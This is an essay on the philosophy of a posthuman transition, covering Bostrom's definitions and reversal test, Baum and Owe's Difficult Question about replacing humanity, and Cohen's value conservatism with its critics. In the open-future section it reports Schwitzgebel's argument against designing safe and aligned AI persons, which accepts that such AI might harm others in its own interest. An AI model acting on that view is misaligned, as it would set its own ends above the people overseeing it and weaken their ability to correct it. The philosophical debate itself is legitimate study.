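# Preserving the Past and Leaving the Future Open in a Transition to Posthuman Civilisation

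## What is being preserved, and what is an open future?

The ethics of a posthuman transition concerns what a civilisation should keep, and what it may change or end, once it can redesign its members and surroundings. These decisions could be very large and hard to undo, and the usual sources of guidance conflict. Environmental ethics and the care of cultural heritage give many reasons to protect what exists, while medicine and education assume that people can improve on what they find. The conflict is fairly mild when the changes are small, but much more serious when a change would produce a different kind of being.

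### Posthumans and the routes to them

The standard definition of a posthuman comes from transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to extend human capacities and lifespans. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they are no longer unambiguously human by current standards. This definition does not imply that humans have died out. Some authors write as if people could become posthuman by thinking about themselves differently, but Bostrom regards this as a confusion because becoming posthuman would require radical changes to brains and bodies.

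Bostrom (2008) proposed a sharper test in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He counts a being as posthuman if it has at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he lists are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. The definition is less demanding than the word "posthuman" suggests, since a woman who stayed vigorous for 500 years but otherwise thought and felt as people do now would qualify. Some posthumans would be recognisably the people they used to be, with the same friendships and sense of humour, while others might share almost nothing with any human who ever lived.

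A transition is the period in which a human civilisation becomes one made up of or led by posthumans. It could take decades or many centuries, and unchanged humans could live throughout it and afterwards.

Writers usually discuss three routes to a posthuman civilisation. Enhancement would profoundly change a biological human through many small alterations, using genetic engineering, drugs, anti-ageing therapies or devices connected to the brain. Uploading would run a person's mind on a computer from a detailed record of the brain, and the upload could keep backup copies and travel as information at the speed of light. Artificial successors would be synthetic intelligences that had never been human. The routes differ in whether existing people survive. Enhancement starts with an existing person and plausibly ends with the same one. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the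 original person or a copy. Artificial successors would be new beings, so existing people would survive only if the two lived alongside each other.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) makes an early case for the transition. He argues that human biology permits only a tiny part of the possible range of thoughts, feelings and activities. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy, and humans may be similarly unable to grasp those of posthumans. It would be odd if none of the unexplored range contained very valuable ways of living, so he thinks we have reason to explore it.

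Bostrom argues that posthuman goods may matter to people alive now even if nobody can yet appreciate them. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which ties a person's values to the desires she would wish to have if she knew the thing in question perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. On that theory, a person can already hold values she has not discovered, and these may include some posthuman goods. The argument depends on the theory, and Bostrom concedes in the 2008 paper that better acquaintance might also lead people to stop valuing the enhancements.

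The core value of *Transhumanist Values* is the opportunity to explore. People have no duty to change and may stay as they are if they prefer. Bostrom attaches three conditions: security against catastrophes that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently curtail its potential, technological progress, and wide access, so that the opportunity is not limited to a small elite. He also sees wide access as a reason for urgency, since about 150,000 people die every day without having had the opportunity.

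The essay also firmly opposes replacing existing people. Bostrom imagines somebody painlessly killing the whole human population and putting six billion new and very similar people in its place. He writes that people ought to resist this strongly because it would mean six billion involuntary deaths: "Human beings are not disposable." For similar reasons, he wants existing people to have the chance to become posthuman themselves. He thinks it would be worse if new posthumans merely joined them, and worse still if new posthumans replaced them. So Bostrom, though he advocates radical change, is a preservationist about living people. The essay lists diversity of species, creeds and lifestyles among its lesser values, but the argument from six billion deaths applies only to persons.

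Bostrom's opponents mostly want to protect human nature, which could change even if every living person survived. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, calls them bioconservatives, counts Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among them, and describes them as generally opposed to using technology to modify human nature.

### Five things that might survive or fail to

"Preserving humanity" can refer to several things, and each has its own conditions of survival:

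- Living people survive only as the particular people they are. A population of similar newcomers does not keep them.
- The human species survives as long as enough humans go on having human children, whoever those humans happen to be.
- Cultures, as living practices, survive while people speak the language, perform the rites and teach both to somebody else.
- Records and monuments survive as objects or as information: a grammar of the language, a film of the rite, the temple where it took place. They can outlast everyone who understood them.
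- The biosphere consists of Earth's living things and the systems they form. It existed long before humans and could continue without them.

Saving one of these can mean losing another. Bostrom's 2008 paper describes the gentlest path to enhancement, in which new capacities are added to old ones, the changes are gradual and freely chosen, and the subject keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and old relationships. Suppose that everyone alive chooses this path, and that all parents choose the same enhancements for their children. Every person would survive the change, but after a century or two there would be no humans left. Under a permanent ban on enhancement, the species would continue, but people whom anti-ageing treatment could have saved would grow old and die.

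Some parts of culture would survive the gentle path better than others. Bostrom describes a posthuman celebrating a 170th birthday, who still listens to music but talks with friends in a language that grew out of English, about thoughts no unenhanced human could have. Some of the old culture survives in this picture, but it is hard to say how much, even if there were still a library full of English novels.

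### Three meanings of an open future

An open future is one in which many outcomes remain possible and later beings can choose among them. This definition combines three ideas, and a future can satisfy some of them without satisfying all three.

An open future can mean the range of outcomes still within reach. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt applies a comparable idea to individuals. He understands freedom in terms of which options are open to a person and which are closed, and argues that the freedom of future people deserves weight alongside that of people now. The simplest measure of freedom counts a person's options. Most theorists also consider how good the options are, and some consider how varied they are. Schmidt assumes that a person is free to do something only if she is able to do it, so the absence of interference is not enough.

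That view can also be applied to a whole civilisation. The extinction of a species removes the option of living alongside it, but failing to develop a treatment also closes an option, since nobody can choose a treatment that nobody knows how to make. Keeping outcomes possible therefore requires developing new things as well as protecting existing ones. The most serious loss of options is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

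Another idea of an open future is room for novelty, meaning that people are allowed to try what nobody has tried. Bostrom's 2008 paper offers a parable about a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large country probably contains something of great value. In a variation that Bostrom does not include, the elders keep the path over the ridge in good repair but forbid anyone to use it. This preserves every option the tribe had, but the tribe never learns what is on the other side.

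Rules for space exploration work somewhat like this. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) discusses policy documents in which the UN, NASA and the Committee on Space Research pledge to protect other worlds from harmful human influence, chiefly by isolating them from biological contamination. An uncontaminated Mars leaves later generations able to search for native life, settle the planet or leave it alone, whereas careless landings could permanently spoil the search. But while strict isolation lasts, nobody may start a new ecosystem there, so this kind of preservation protects the range of outcomes but holds back novelty. If the rule expires when the search is complete, it only delays the new ecosystem, but if it has no end date, it starts to shrink the range of outcomes too, because an option that nobody may ever take is hardly open.

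The remaining idea concerns who sets successors' aims. Schmidt distinguishes two ways of valuing freedom: promoting it because it does people good, and respecting people as beings who set their own ends. Someone could give successors a great many options and still wrong them by deciding in advance what they will want. Philosophers of childhood describe related rights, which adults hold in trust for a child and a parent can violate years before the child is old enough to use them.

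Artificial successors make the problem more acute, since their makers might choose their desires directly. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an AI which deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They worry especially that makers may be tempted to build servants that cheerfully sacrifice themselves. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, accepts the uncomfortable consequence that persons with proper self-respect cannot be relied on never to harm others when their own interests warrant it. So a generation that leaves its successors free to choose their values cannot also guarantee that they will look after what it hoped to keep.

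Radical change can also close the future. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) imagines a genie that grants a single wish. The genie can change the accessible part of the cosmos in any way physics allows, but it cannot do its own moral reasoning, so people have to supply the moral standard. A wish to fill the cosmos with one kind of happiness would produce more novelty than all of history so far, but it might leave later beings nothing to decide.

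### The Difficult Question

The genie could carry out what Baum and Owe call radical optimisation, which means altering something so thoroughly that it becomes the best it can be by some criterion. It might, for example, rearrange a planet into a giant mind that experiences well-being. Humans are also arrangements of matter, and because evolution shaped them for reproduction rather than moral worth, they are probably not the best possible arrangement by most moral standards. A genie instructed to maximise welfare might therefore replace them.

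Baum and Owe call the resulting problem the Difficult Question. If people could replace humans with something superior in all morally relevant respects, but all humans would die, should they do it? "Preservation" is the view that humans and other Earth-life should continue even when radical optimisation is possible, and "replacement" is the view that something else should take their place if this brings greater moral value. Baum and Owe propose a compromise, the Earth-Cosmos Binary, that keeps Earth and its vicinity for existing life and optimises the rest.

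Many people feel drawn to both answers. Taking a chance to make something better seems good. Belonging to the human species does not seem to confer moral value by itself, and Baum and Owe find the arguments against favouring a species merely for being that species "absolutely compelling". Yet humanity, with all its flaws, seems good, and its end seems an immense loss. It also seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. Many moral theories do not require anyone to optimise. Another consideration, familiar from environmental preservation, is that things can be worth keeping more or less as they are. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's value conservatism similarly holds that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something of somewhat greater value could replace it.

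These convictions seldom conflict in ordinary life, because improvements rarely require everyone to die and substitutes usually lack something the original had. The Difficult Question describes a case in which neither reason applies. Its wording is also ambiguous. If already existing is a morally relevant respect, no replacement could be superior in all such respects, and the opportunity could never arise. The more useful reading is that the replacement has better qualities of its own, being happier, wiser and kinder than people are. The dispute is then about whether anything besides those qualities matters morally, such as the wrong of killing or a claim that existing things have on those who could end them.

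This makes it a harder test than Bostrom's case of the six billion, where the newcomers are no better than the people they replace, so refusing the exchange loses nothing. Here refusing means giving up a benefit, and somebody who was quite sure about Bostrom's case may hesitate.

Loyalty to the human species explains only part of the hesitation. Baum and Owe pose a variant in which all life on Earth would die, and someone who cared nothing for humans in particular could still hesitate over it. The problem could also return after a transition. If the optimisers learned of a better design halfway through their work, they would have to ask whether to replace themselves.

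Baum and Owe set aside cases in which humans merge with their technology or upload their minds, where it is harder to distinguish preservation from replacement. They think clear replacement is arguably more probable. Excluding these cases simplifies their question but leaves out much of what Bostrom hopes for.

Preservation, as they understand it, means keeping conditions within some range, which still allows a good deal of change. For humanity, that range excludes extinction. How much change is acceptable depends on what is being preserved. A language can gain thousands of new words and stay in daily use, whereas a temple cannot lose many of its stones. The cosmos is always changing, so preserving it could only mean protecting it from rapid and radical alteration by a technological civilisation.

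The range is harder to fix for people. Bostrom observes that an adult can think vastly better than she could as an infant, and that nobody considers growing up a misfortune for the infant. A preservationist who accepts that much change within one life needs a reason to object to the next step, from human to posthuman. The rule against extinction does not obviously supply one, since on the gentle path the species ends without anyone being killed. If that ending would be a loss, the reason must lie in the species itself or in the human ways of life that went with it.

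## Does what already exists have a claim that a better replacement lacks?

Value conservatism may be one reason to regret the end of the human species on the gentle path, since it applies to many sorts of valuable things. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended it as a bias in favour of what already exists. One of his favourite examples was All Souls, his Oxford college, which he thought could rightly refuse some reforms even if they would bring it into line with modern research universities.

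A bias towards what already exists need not go with right-wing politics, and Cohen himself was a socialist. McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* contrasts him with Roger Scruton, who had a similar attitude to the existing world but was also politically conservative.

### Cohen's three ideas

Most of the essay is about particular value. To value a thing in this way is to care about it as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains. To adapt one of Cohen's examples, suppose that a museum could obtain a Picasso slightly better than its Tintoretto, but only by destroying the Tintoretto. Curators who happily agreed would be valuing the Tintoretto only for the beauty it contains. Cohen points out that a person can decide to value a painting until something better comes along, but can't decide to cherish it on those terms.

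He turns this into an argument:

1. A thing with intrinsic value (value in itself, whatever its consequences) deserves to be cherished.
2. People do not regard a thing as worth cherishing if they see no reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. People who care only about value never have a reason to regret a thing's destruction as such, because an equally good replacement makes up the whole loss.

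So people who care only about value fail to treat valuable things as they deserve, and a bias towards existing things is right. The third step is close to true by definition and the second is plausible, so the argument depends mostly on the first.

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2008) explains in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* that a buyer choosing between the two paintings in advance might happily take the Picasso, but someone who already had the Tintoretto would find it hard to give up. The difficulty therefore cannot come from the paintings themselves or from any trouble in comparing them. Cohen can agree with a utilitarian, who wants as much good as possible, about how much value each painting has, while disagreeing about how to respond to that value.

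Cohen's second idea is personal value. People value some things because of a special relation to them, even if those things are not otherwise good. Cohen, for example, was attached to an old pencil eraser that he did not consider especially valuable. Personal value gives a reason to the person who has the relation, whereas particular value is supposed to give everyone a reason.

The essay's third idea, which it treats more briefly, is that some things must be accepted as given, because not everything can or should be shaped to human aims. Cohen calls an attitude of universal mastery "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", and one of his examples is a man who slowly replaces the flesh parts of his body with artificial ones.

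All three ideas could apply to a language with ten remaining speakers. Its particular value would give anyone some reason to keep it, and its speakers would have a further reason because it is theirs. The third idea would count against a planner who regarded every language as raw material for a better one.

The bias holds only within limits. Cohen wrote that the conservative does not replace a valuable thing "even (within limits) by something more valuable". He called conservatism an expensive taste because conservatives sacrifice value to keep valuable things, but he did not say how much value they should sacrifice. In an early version of the essay, he compared himself to a cook who cares more about which ingredients go into a cake than about their proportions. Harry (2007) objected in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, that the relative weight of different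 values is also a philosophical question, and that people need the answer to decide what to do.

The unspecified strength of the bias towards what already exists matters a great deal for a posthuman transition, because advocates of replacement usually have enormous gains in mind, such as a planet-sized mind full of well-being. A modest bias would protect existing things from slightly better replacements, but it would seldom stop a change on that scale.

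### A numerical illustration

To see how a limited bias works, suppose that an existing thing is worth 100 and that destroying it carries an extra loss of 30. The conservative refuses a replacement worth 120, which gains only 20, but accepts one worth 200, which gains 100. Bader (2013) gives the general rule in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays. The replacement should go ahead only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of the replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra value of the existing thing.

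Now suppose that improvements arrive one at a time, each worth 20 more than the last, and that each new thing carries the same extra 30 once it exists. The conservative refuses the first because the gain of 20 is less than the 30 that would be lost, and would refuse each of the others for the same reason. Ten such steps would have raised the value from 100 to 300. But if somebody offers the thing worth 300 straight away, the gain is 200 and the conservative accepts. The two routes have the same start and end, so it seems odd that someone who dislikes losing things would refuse every small change but accept the large one.

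The rationale for the verdicts is that the slow route destroys ten valuable things and the fast route destroys one. That is a good reason if each step is a replacement, as when a city demolishes its concert hall every decade to build a slightly better one. But many gradual changes improve a thing without replacing it. If the owners of a concert hall improve the acoustics this year and the seats next year, it is still the same hall.

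| How 100 becomes 300 | Gain at each step | Extra loss at each step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replacement | 200 | 30 | Accept |
| Ten replacements, each ending one thing and starting another | 20 | 30 | Refuse every step |
| Ten changes that leave the original in being | 20 | 0 | Accept every step |
| Ten changes that each wear away a tenth of the original | 20 | 3 | Accept every step |

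The puzzle disappears both when small changes leave the original in existence and when they use it up gradually. But the last row should worry a conservative, because the original is gone by the end, just as it would be after a single replacement, and no single step was worth refusing. If the original instead ends all at once, say at the sixth change, the conservative takes five steps, reaches 200 and stops. Where to stop then depends on when a changing thing ceases to be what it was, which nobody can date for a language or a species.

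Bader raises a related difficulty about how the extra value grows. If every valuable thing gets a fixed 30 in extra value, ten minor things worth 10 each count for 400 together, while one great thing worth 200 counts for only 230. A conservative who could save only one group would have to give up the great thing. If the extra value instead grows faster than the original value, the bias favours a few great things over many lesser ones. Cohen does not say which he prefers.

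Bader also asks whether existing bad things might count for worse than their value, if existing good things count for more than theirs. An institution with a value of −100 and an extra −30 for existing would count as −130, so it would be worth replacing with one worth −120. Once the new institution existed, it would count as −150, and a replacement worth −140 would look like another improvement. A society could repeat this until it was utterly miserable. Cohen could restrict the bias to good things, but he would then have to explain why it doesn't also apply to bad ones.

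### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspect that many preferences for existing arrangements are mistakes. Their paper *The Reversal Test* (2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one experiment it describes, students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate for filling in a questionnaire, and could then swap. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may just have become fond of their mugs, and that this would not be an error.

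Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their existing service, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep theirs, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable supply.

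Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If people think that changing a certain quantity in one direction would be bad overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, they are committed to thinking that its present value is a local optimum, a point from which small moves in either direction make things worse. Few of the possible values of a quantity are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one. They therefore owe an explanation of why neither change would help. If they have none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

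Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Critics fear that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering intelligence would then be good. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so the critics have to explain why the present level is about right.

They consider four explanations:

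- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt this for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from the savanna and because evolution selects for reproduction, not for good lives.
- The costs of switching may exceed the benefits, which might justify the United States in keeping its customary units of measurement. For intelligence, they think the costs would be temporary and the benefits permanent.
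- The change may be too risky. They reply that surprises can also be good, and that a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire human intelligence could not have foreseen literature or music.
- Morality may concern only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do, and a radical enhancement might turn an existing person into someone else. They answer, as Bostrom does elsewhere, with the comparison to growing up.

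A more elaborate version, the Double Reversal Test, takes all these explanations into account at once. A poison has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people were before the disaster. It would be absurd to add new poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher intelligence is welcome then, it would have been just as welcome if there had never been any poison.

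The test does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so a person can reasonably oppose both that change and its reverse. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the simple test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. A posthuman transition would be such a change. They suggest repeating the double test, imagining one poisoning after another, until intelligence is far above today's level and nobody would want to reverse any of the steps.

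### Can a bias towards the status quo be rational?

Cohen knew of the test and replied in a footnote that its caveats exclude his view. Bostrom and Ord do say that they are judging only consequences and that there may be other moral constraints. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, thinks these caveats aren't enough to exempt Cohen's view. If people have a reason to preserve valuable things, the world is plausibly better in one respect when they act on that reason, so Cohen's principle also affects how good the consequences are.

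Nebel's own defence is that a preference can be rational even if it depends on what the status quo happens to be. He defines status quo bias more neutrally than Bostrom and Ord do, as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the tendency is a mistake, though it often is. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with the signs reversed and everyone's memories adjusted. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, even though people drive on the left now.

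In other cases the status quo contains something worth keeping. The Book of Job ends with God giving Job ten new children after the deaths of the first ten, but Job still has good reason to wish that the first ten had lived. Cohen's principle gives the opponent of enhancement a similar answer to the reversal test. Raising and lowering intelligence could both damage something valuable that exists now, such as present ways of life. That would be a reason against each, so it would not be a coincidence that both look worse. Similarly, replacing the Tintoretto destroys it whether the new painting is slightly better or slightly worse.

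Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons in favour of greater intelligence may still be stronger. The Double Reversal Test suggests that they often are. When the poison is about to leave the water, rising intelligence threatens existing ways of life just as an enhancement would, so Cohen's principle implies some reason to keep the poison, though hardly anyone feels that there is one. A conservative might answer that we have reason only to avoid destroying valuable things, not to stop them from passing away by themselves. But Cohen cannot easily say this, since he thought that conservatism sometimes requires active preservation. The better answer is probably that the reason to keep the poison exists but is weak, at least where the gain in intelligence is modest.

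### Is it existence or attachment?

Chappell called Cohen's argument the best objection to utilitarianism he had ever encountered, but he had a doubt about it. Everyone is biased towards the people they love, and would not wish for a world in which they had even better relationships with completely different people. He thinks this may only show that love distorts our preferences, in a way that is fortunate but perhaps not strictly rational. Cohen turns this bias into a principle that even people with no personal connection to a valuable thing should want to keep it.

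Many of the most persuasive examples cannot settle this question. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a utilitarian reply to Chappell, considers a button that would replace someone's children or spouse with slightly better ones. Most people would be horrified, but love is enough to explain the horror, as is the wrongness of killing if the originals would die. A proper test of Cohen's principle needs something that nobody loves and that is not a person.

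Chappell discusses two cases. In the first, God has replaced something beautiful, too far away for its light ever to reach us, with something better. It is hard to feel any regret, which suggests that existing is not enough to give a thing a special claim, and that it also needs some connection to us. In the second, scientists could make the strange organisms in an Antarctic lake, frozen for millennia, more interesting by exposing them to radiation. Doing so seems repugnant, even though nobody has had anything to do with the lake before. Chappell wonders whether replacing the organisms creates the connection. He also notes that the philosopher Peter Singer doubts whether such intuitions reveal anything except human biases.

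Cohen's examples can also be explained another way. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass considers an opponent of conservatism who judges acts by the total value they produce and counts history and rarity as sources of value. For this opponent, the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is worth more than an identical pen, so keeping it already maximises value. All Souls may likewise lose more than it gains by modernising. The opponent also has a clear rule, which is to replace things whenever doing so raises the total, and Sass thinks that conservatives need an equally principled account of their limits. Sass is still sympathetic to conservatives, and argues that there may be stronger reason to preserve a historic building than to put up a new one of exactly equal value.

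These disputes led philosophers to separate several views that Cohen's essay had not distinguished. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) describes three. Existential conservatism, which he attributes to Cohen, holds that there is reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for more than its usefulness. Attitudinal conservatism, which comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, holds that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value. Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, bases the reason to preserve a thing on what is good for that thing.

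Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he thinks that a bias towards existing things does not follow. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses in the course of acquiring another, equally valuable for the same reason, can care about the dresses for their own sake and still have no great cause for regret. Existential conservatism also protects too much, since it implies that we have reason to make sandcastles last for ever and to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Nor does it support recovering things already lost. If a forger's version of the missing second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* turned up and could be exchanged for the original, most people would want the exchange, even though the forgery is the one that exists.

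Attitudinal conservatism deals with these cases better. On Scheffler's account, valuing a thing involves attachment, and people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with. That explains the bias against replacements, since nobody is acquainted with a thing that does not exist yet. But the account leaves out too much, because it gives no protection to a wilderness that no human has ever visited, even against someone who wants to destroy it to make a prettier one.

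In Nebel's alternative, some things, like people, have a status that makes them worth caring about for their own sakes. If continuing to exist is good for such a thing, there is reason to preserve it. A possible replacement has no matching claim, because coming into existence is not better for it than never existing. The view gives no such reason to preserve pleasure, since people want pleasure for the sake of whoever feels it. Fading may not be bad for a pavement drawing if the artist meant it to fade, so there may be no such reason to preserve it either.

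The view is most convincing for living people, who plainly can do well or badly. Nebel is inclined to include ecosystems, works of art and friendships, but he does not insist on it. If only beings that can feel have a good of their own, then the end of a language or species is no loss to the language or species itself, and this kind of conservatism would protect only its living speakers or members.

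O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour his thesis over more ordinary theories of value, but that a case called Mirrored Histories does. To try to isolate the claim about existence, O'Brien compares two histories in which time has no beginning and no end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so a difference in the amount of value cannot explain a preference for the second history. Someone who still prefers it probably does so because only the first history contains a destruction.

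Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, accepts that the case isolates the right intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong enough. Cohen believed that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree, but someone with no preference between the two histories would not seem at all insane. Quigley concludes that the ordinary disposition must have another source, and suggests familiarity. People put time and attention into the things around them, become attached, and suffer when the attachment breaks. This explains attachment to the eraser as well as the Tintoretto. It also explains attachment to some things that are gone, such as a childhood home, and occasionally to things that have never existed. Someone who has spent years designing a dream house would do better to build that house than a slightly finer one of a different design.

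Quigley's account seems to concede Chappell's point that the bias is really attachment. Quigley uses Cohen's third idea to explain why people should keep a disposition that makes them turn down improvements. A person who accepts nothing as given, and is always ready to exchange a spouse or a home for a better one, is unlikely ever to be content. The benefit of acceptance comes largely from not making the comparison at all, so working out its advantages each time an improvement came along would be self-defeating.

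This account is probably the easiest to defend, since few people deny that attachments matter, but it is also the most modest. Quigley weighs the pain of breaking an attachment against the benefits of change, and accepts that the benefits are often greater. The protection lasts only as long as somebody is attached, and attachments fade. The great-grandchildren of the last humans might have no attachment to human life and a strong attachment to whatever had replaced it.

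### The moving baseline

The same difficulty arises for Cohen's stronger claim. Suppose the replacement worth 120 in the earlier example goes ahead anyway, by mistake or by force. Because it now exists, it carries an extra 30, so people who refused to lose 130 for a gain of 120 now compare the same loss with a gain of 150. As Bader observes, they should lament the replacement beforehand but be glad of it, or at least not mind, once it has happened.

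Bader asks why the extra 30 should not count in advance, since everyone can foresee that the replacement will have it. If it does count, the bias cancels out and the replacement should go ahead. Cohen could reply that value that depends on a choice cannot help justify that choice. This reply would restore the bias before the replacement, but it would not prevent the change of mind afterwards.

The bias also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the thing worth 100 could be replaced by something worth 120 or something worth 140. Only the second gains more than 30, so it is the right choice. If people wrongly choose the first, switching to the second would then gain only 20, so under the bias they should keep what they have, although they should never have chosen it.

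Cohen also extends his bias to things that do not exist yet but will. Bader infers that if a replacement is coming whatever anyone does, it already has the same kind of claim as the thing it will replace, so there is nothing special to regret. This has the strange consequence that people who believe a posthuman civilisation is inevitable would have less reason to mourn the human one than people who think the matter is still open.

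None of this has to be contradictory. Nebel points out that someone who prefers the first thing while it exists, and the second once it has replaced the first, never holds both preferences at once. Chappell suspects that Cohen would not even object to time travellers who went back and arranged for something better to come into existence in the first place. The bias rules out replacing what already exists, but it doesn't imply that history took the best course.

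A practical problem is that a group could force a transition through against everyone's wishes and then immediately appeal to the bias towards existing things to defend the result. Bader suggests thinking of existing things as having a status that others must respect, rather than as having extra value. On this view, a wrongful act remains wrong even if its result deserves protection. For example, a child conceived through deceit has the same claims as any other child, but we don't conclude that the deceit was acceptable.

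On either reading, the bias towards what already exists would also favour a posthuman civilisation worth having, once it existed. Cohen's argument would give its members a reason to keep it even if they could replace it with a restored and somewhat better version of human civilisation. The reason humans once had to refuse replacement by posthumans would also be a reason for posthumans to refuse a successor only slightly better than themselves.

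## May human beings be changed or replaced by something better?

Cohen hoped to protect existing things, including human beings. He imagined a genetic change that would rid people of envy, and concluded that he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they help make humans the creatures we cherish. He wrote only a few lines on the subject, and did not say how much change his bias toward existing things rules out, or whether it still holds when the replacement is a different kind of being with a far better life.

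### Cohen's conservatism and human nature

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, developed these remarks into an argument against enhancement, which they then rejected. In one version, based on particular value, people who exchanged human nature for a better one would be treating it as disposable. This version avoids an old problem for bioconservatives, which is that it is hard to explain why human nature should be especially good when evolution shaped it blindly. Cohen's view does not require it to be especially good. If humans had evolved differently, their nature would have had the same claim to be preserved, simply because it existed.

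The argument covers only changes to people alive now, unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing, and not just particular humans. Future children have no nature yet to preserve. But Cohen seems to have worried mainly about genetic changes to the unborn.

The other version relies on personal value, or in Cohen's words, on the fact that human beings "are us". If a person is fond of her own flaws, that is a reason not to force an improvement on her. But few advocates of enhancement want to force anybody, and the unborn can't be fond of features they don't have. To cover voluntary enhancement and people not yet born, the argument has to appeal to a collective attachment to the nature that humans acquired over a long shared history.

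Pugh and colleagues think a thing's history matters more here than its bare existence. Suppose Michelangelo could make a sculpture of Eve, even better than his David, but only by destroying the David for its rare material. That seems wrong. Now suppose he has enough material for both, but as soon as he finishes the Eve, he thinks of something even better that would use up its material. Destroying the Eve seems much easier to accept, although it exists just as much as the David does. This supports Quigley's suspicion that attachment explains most of our reaction to Cohen's examples.

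They give several reasons why neither version amounts to a general objection. Cohen said that justice always overrides the bias. He also thought that nobody should be worse off through sheer bad luck, and genes are a clear case of such luck, so his own principles might require some enhancements. Humanity's survival might also override the bias if small groups become able to destroy everyone and only better moral dispositions would stop them.

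Other enhancements preserve existing things. In one of the paper's examples, Edward's father dies at 72, regretting what he never did, and Edward takes a drug that gives him thirty more years without ageing. The drug preserves a valuable life, along with the memory and hearing Edward would have lost with age. In another example, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage, after therapy has failed. Cohen used envy to show that bad features can be worth keeping, but Charles has good reason to give his up to preserve his marriage, which he values more.

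A change can also go beyond preservation and still respect what exists. Pugh and colleagues call such changes "organic". All Souls College remained All Souls when it acquired plumbing and electricity, but a glass tower in its main quad would spoil it, even if it were built slowly. They judge whether a change is organic by its continuity with the thing's form and function, in light of the thing's history. By this standard, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century did not change human nature in a way that anyone needs to regret. They admit that they cannot say exactly what makes a change organic.

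They also discuss Bernard Williams's worry that wanting to improve humanity expresses hatred of it. A man who leaves his wife for somebody more charming is disloyal, but parents can love a child without reservation and still try to improve her. So wanting to improve humans need not be like wanting to replace them.

The remaining objection is to radical changes that break with the past. The paper's example is a proposal, discussed by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, to make all newborn children female. Even if the outcome were better, the break with the existing human form of life would be a reason to refuse. There may also be some reason to prefer drugs that adjust the brain's own chemistry over artificial body parts that work better. But the gentle path to enhancement ends with no humans, even if every step is organic, and this argument does not show what, if anything, is lost along the way.

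### Partiality to humanity

*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), by the same three philosophers, tries another approach. Most people think that someone who can save only one person from a fire may choose her own mother over a stranger. This partiality needs no special theory of value, and perhaps humans may favour humanity in a similar way. The obvious worry is that a racist could use the same argument to defend favouring his own race.

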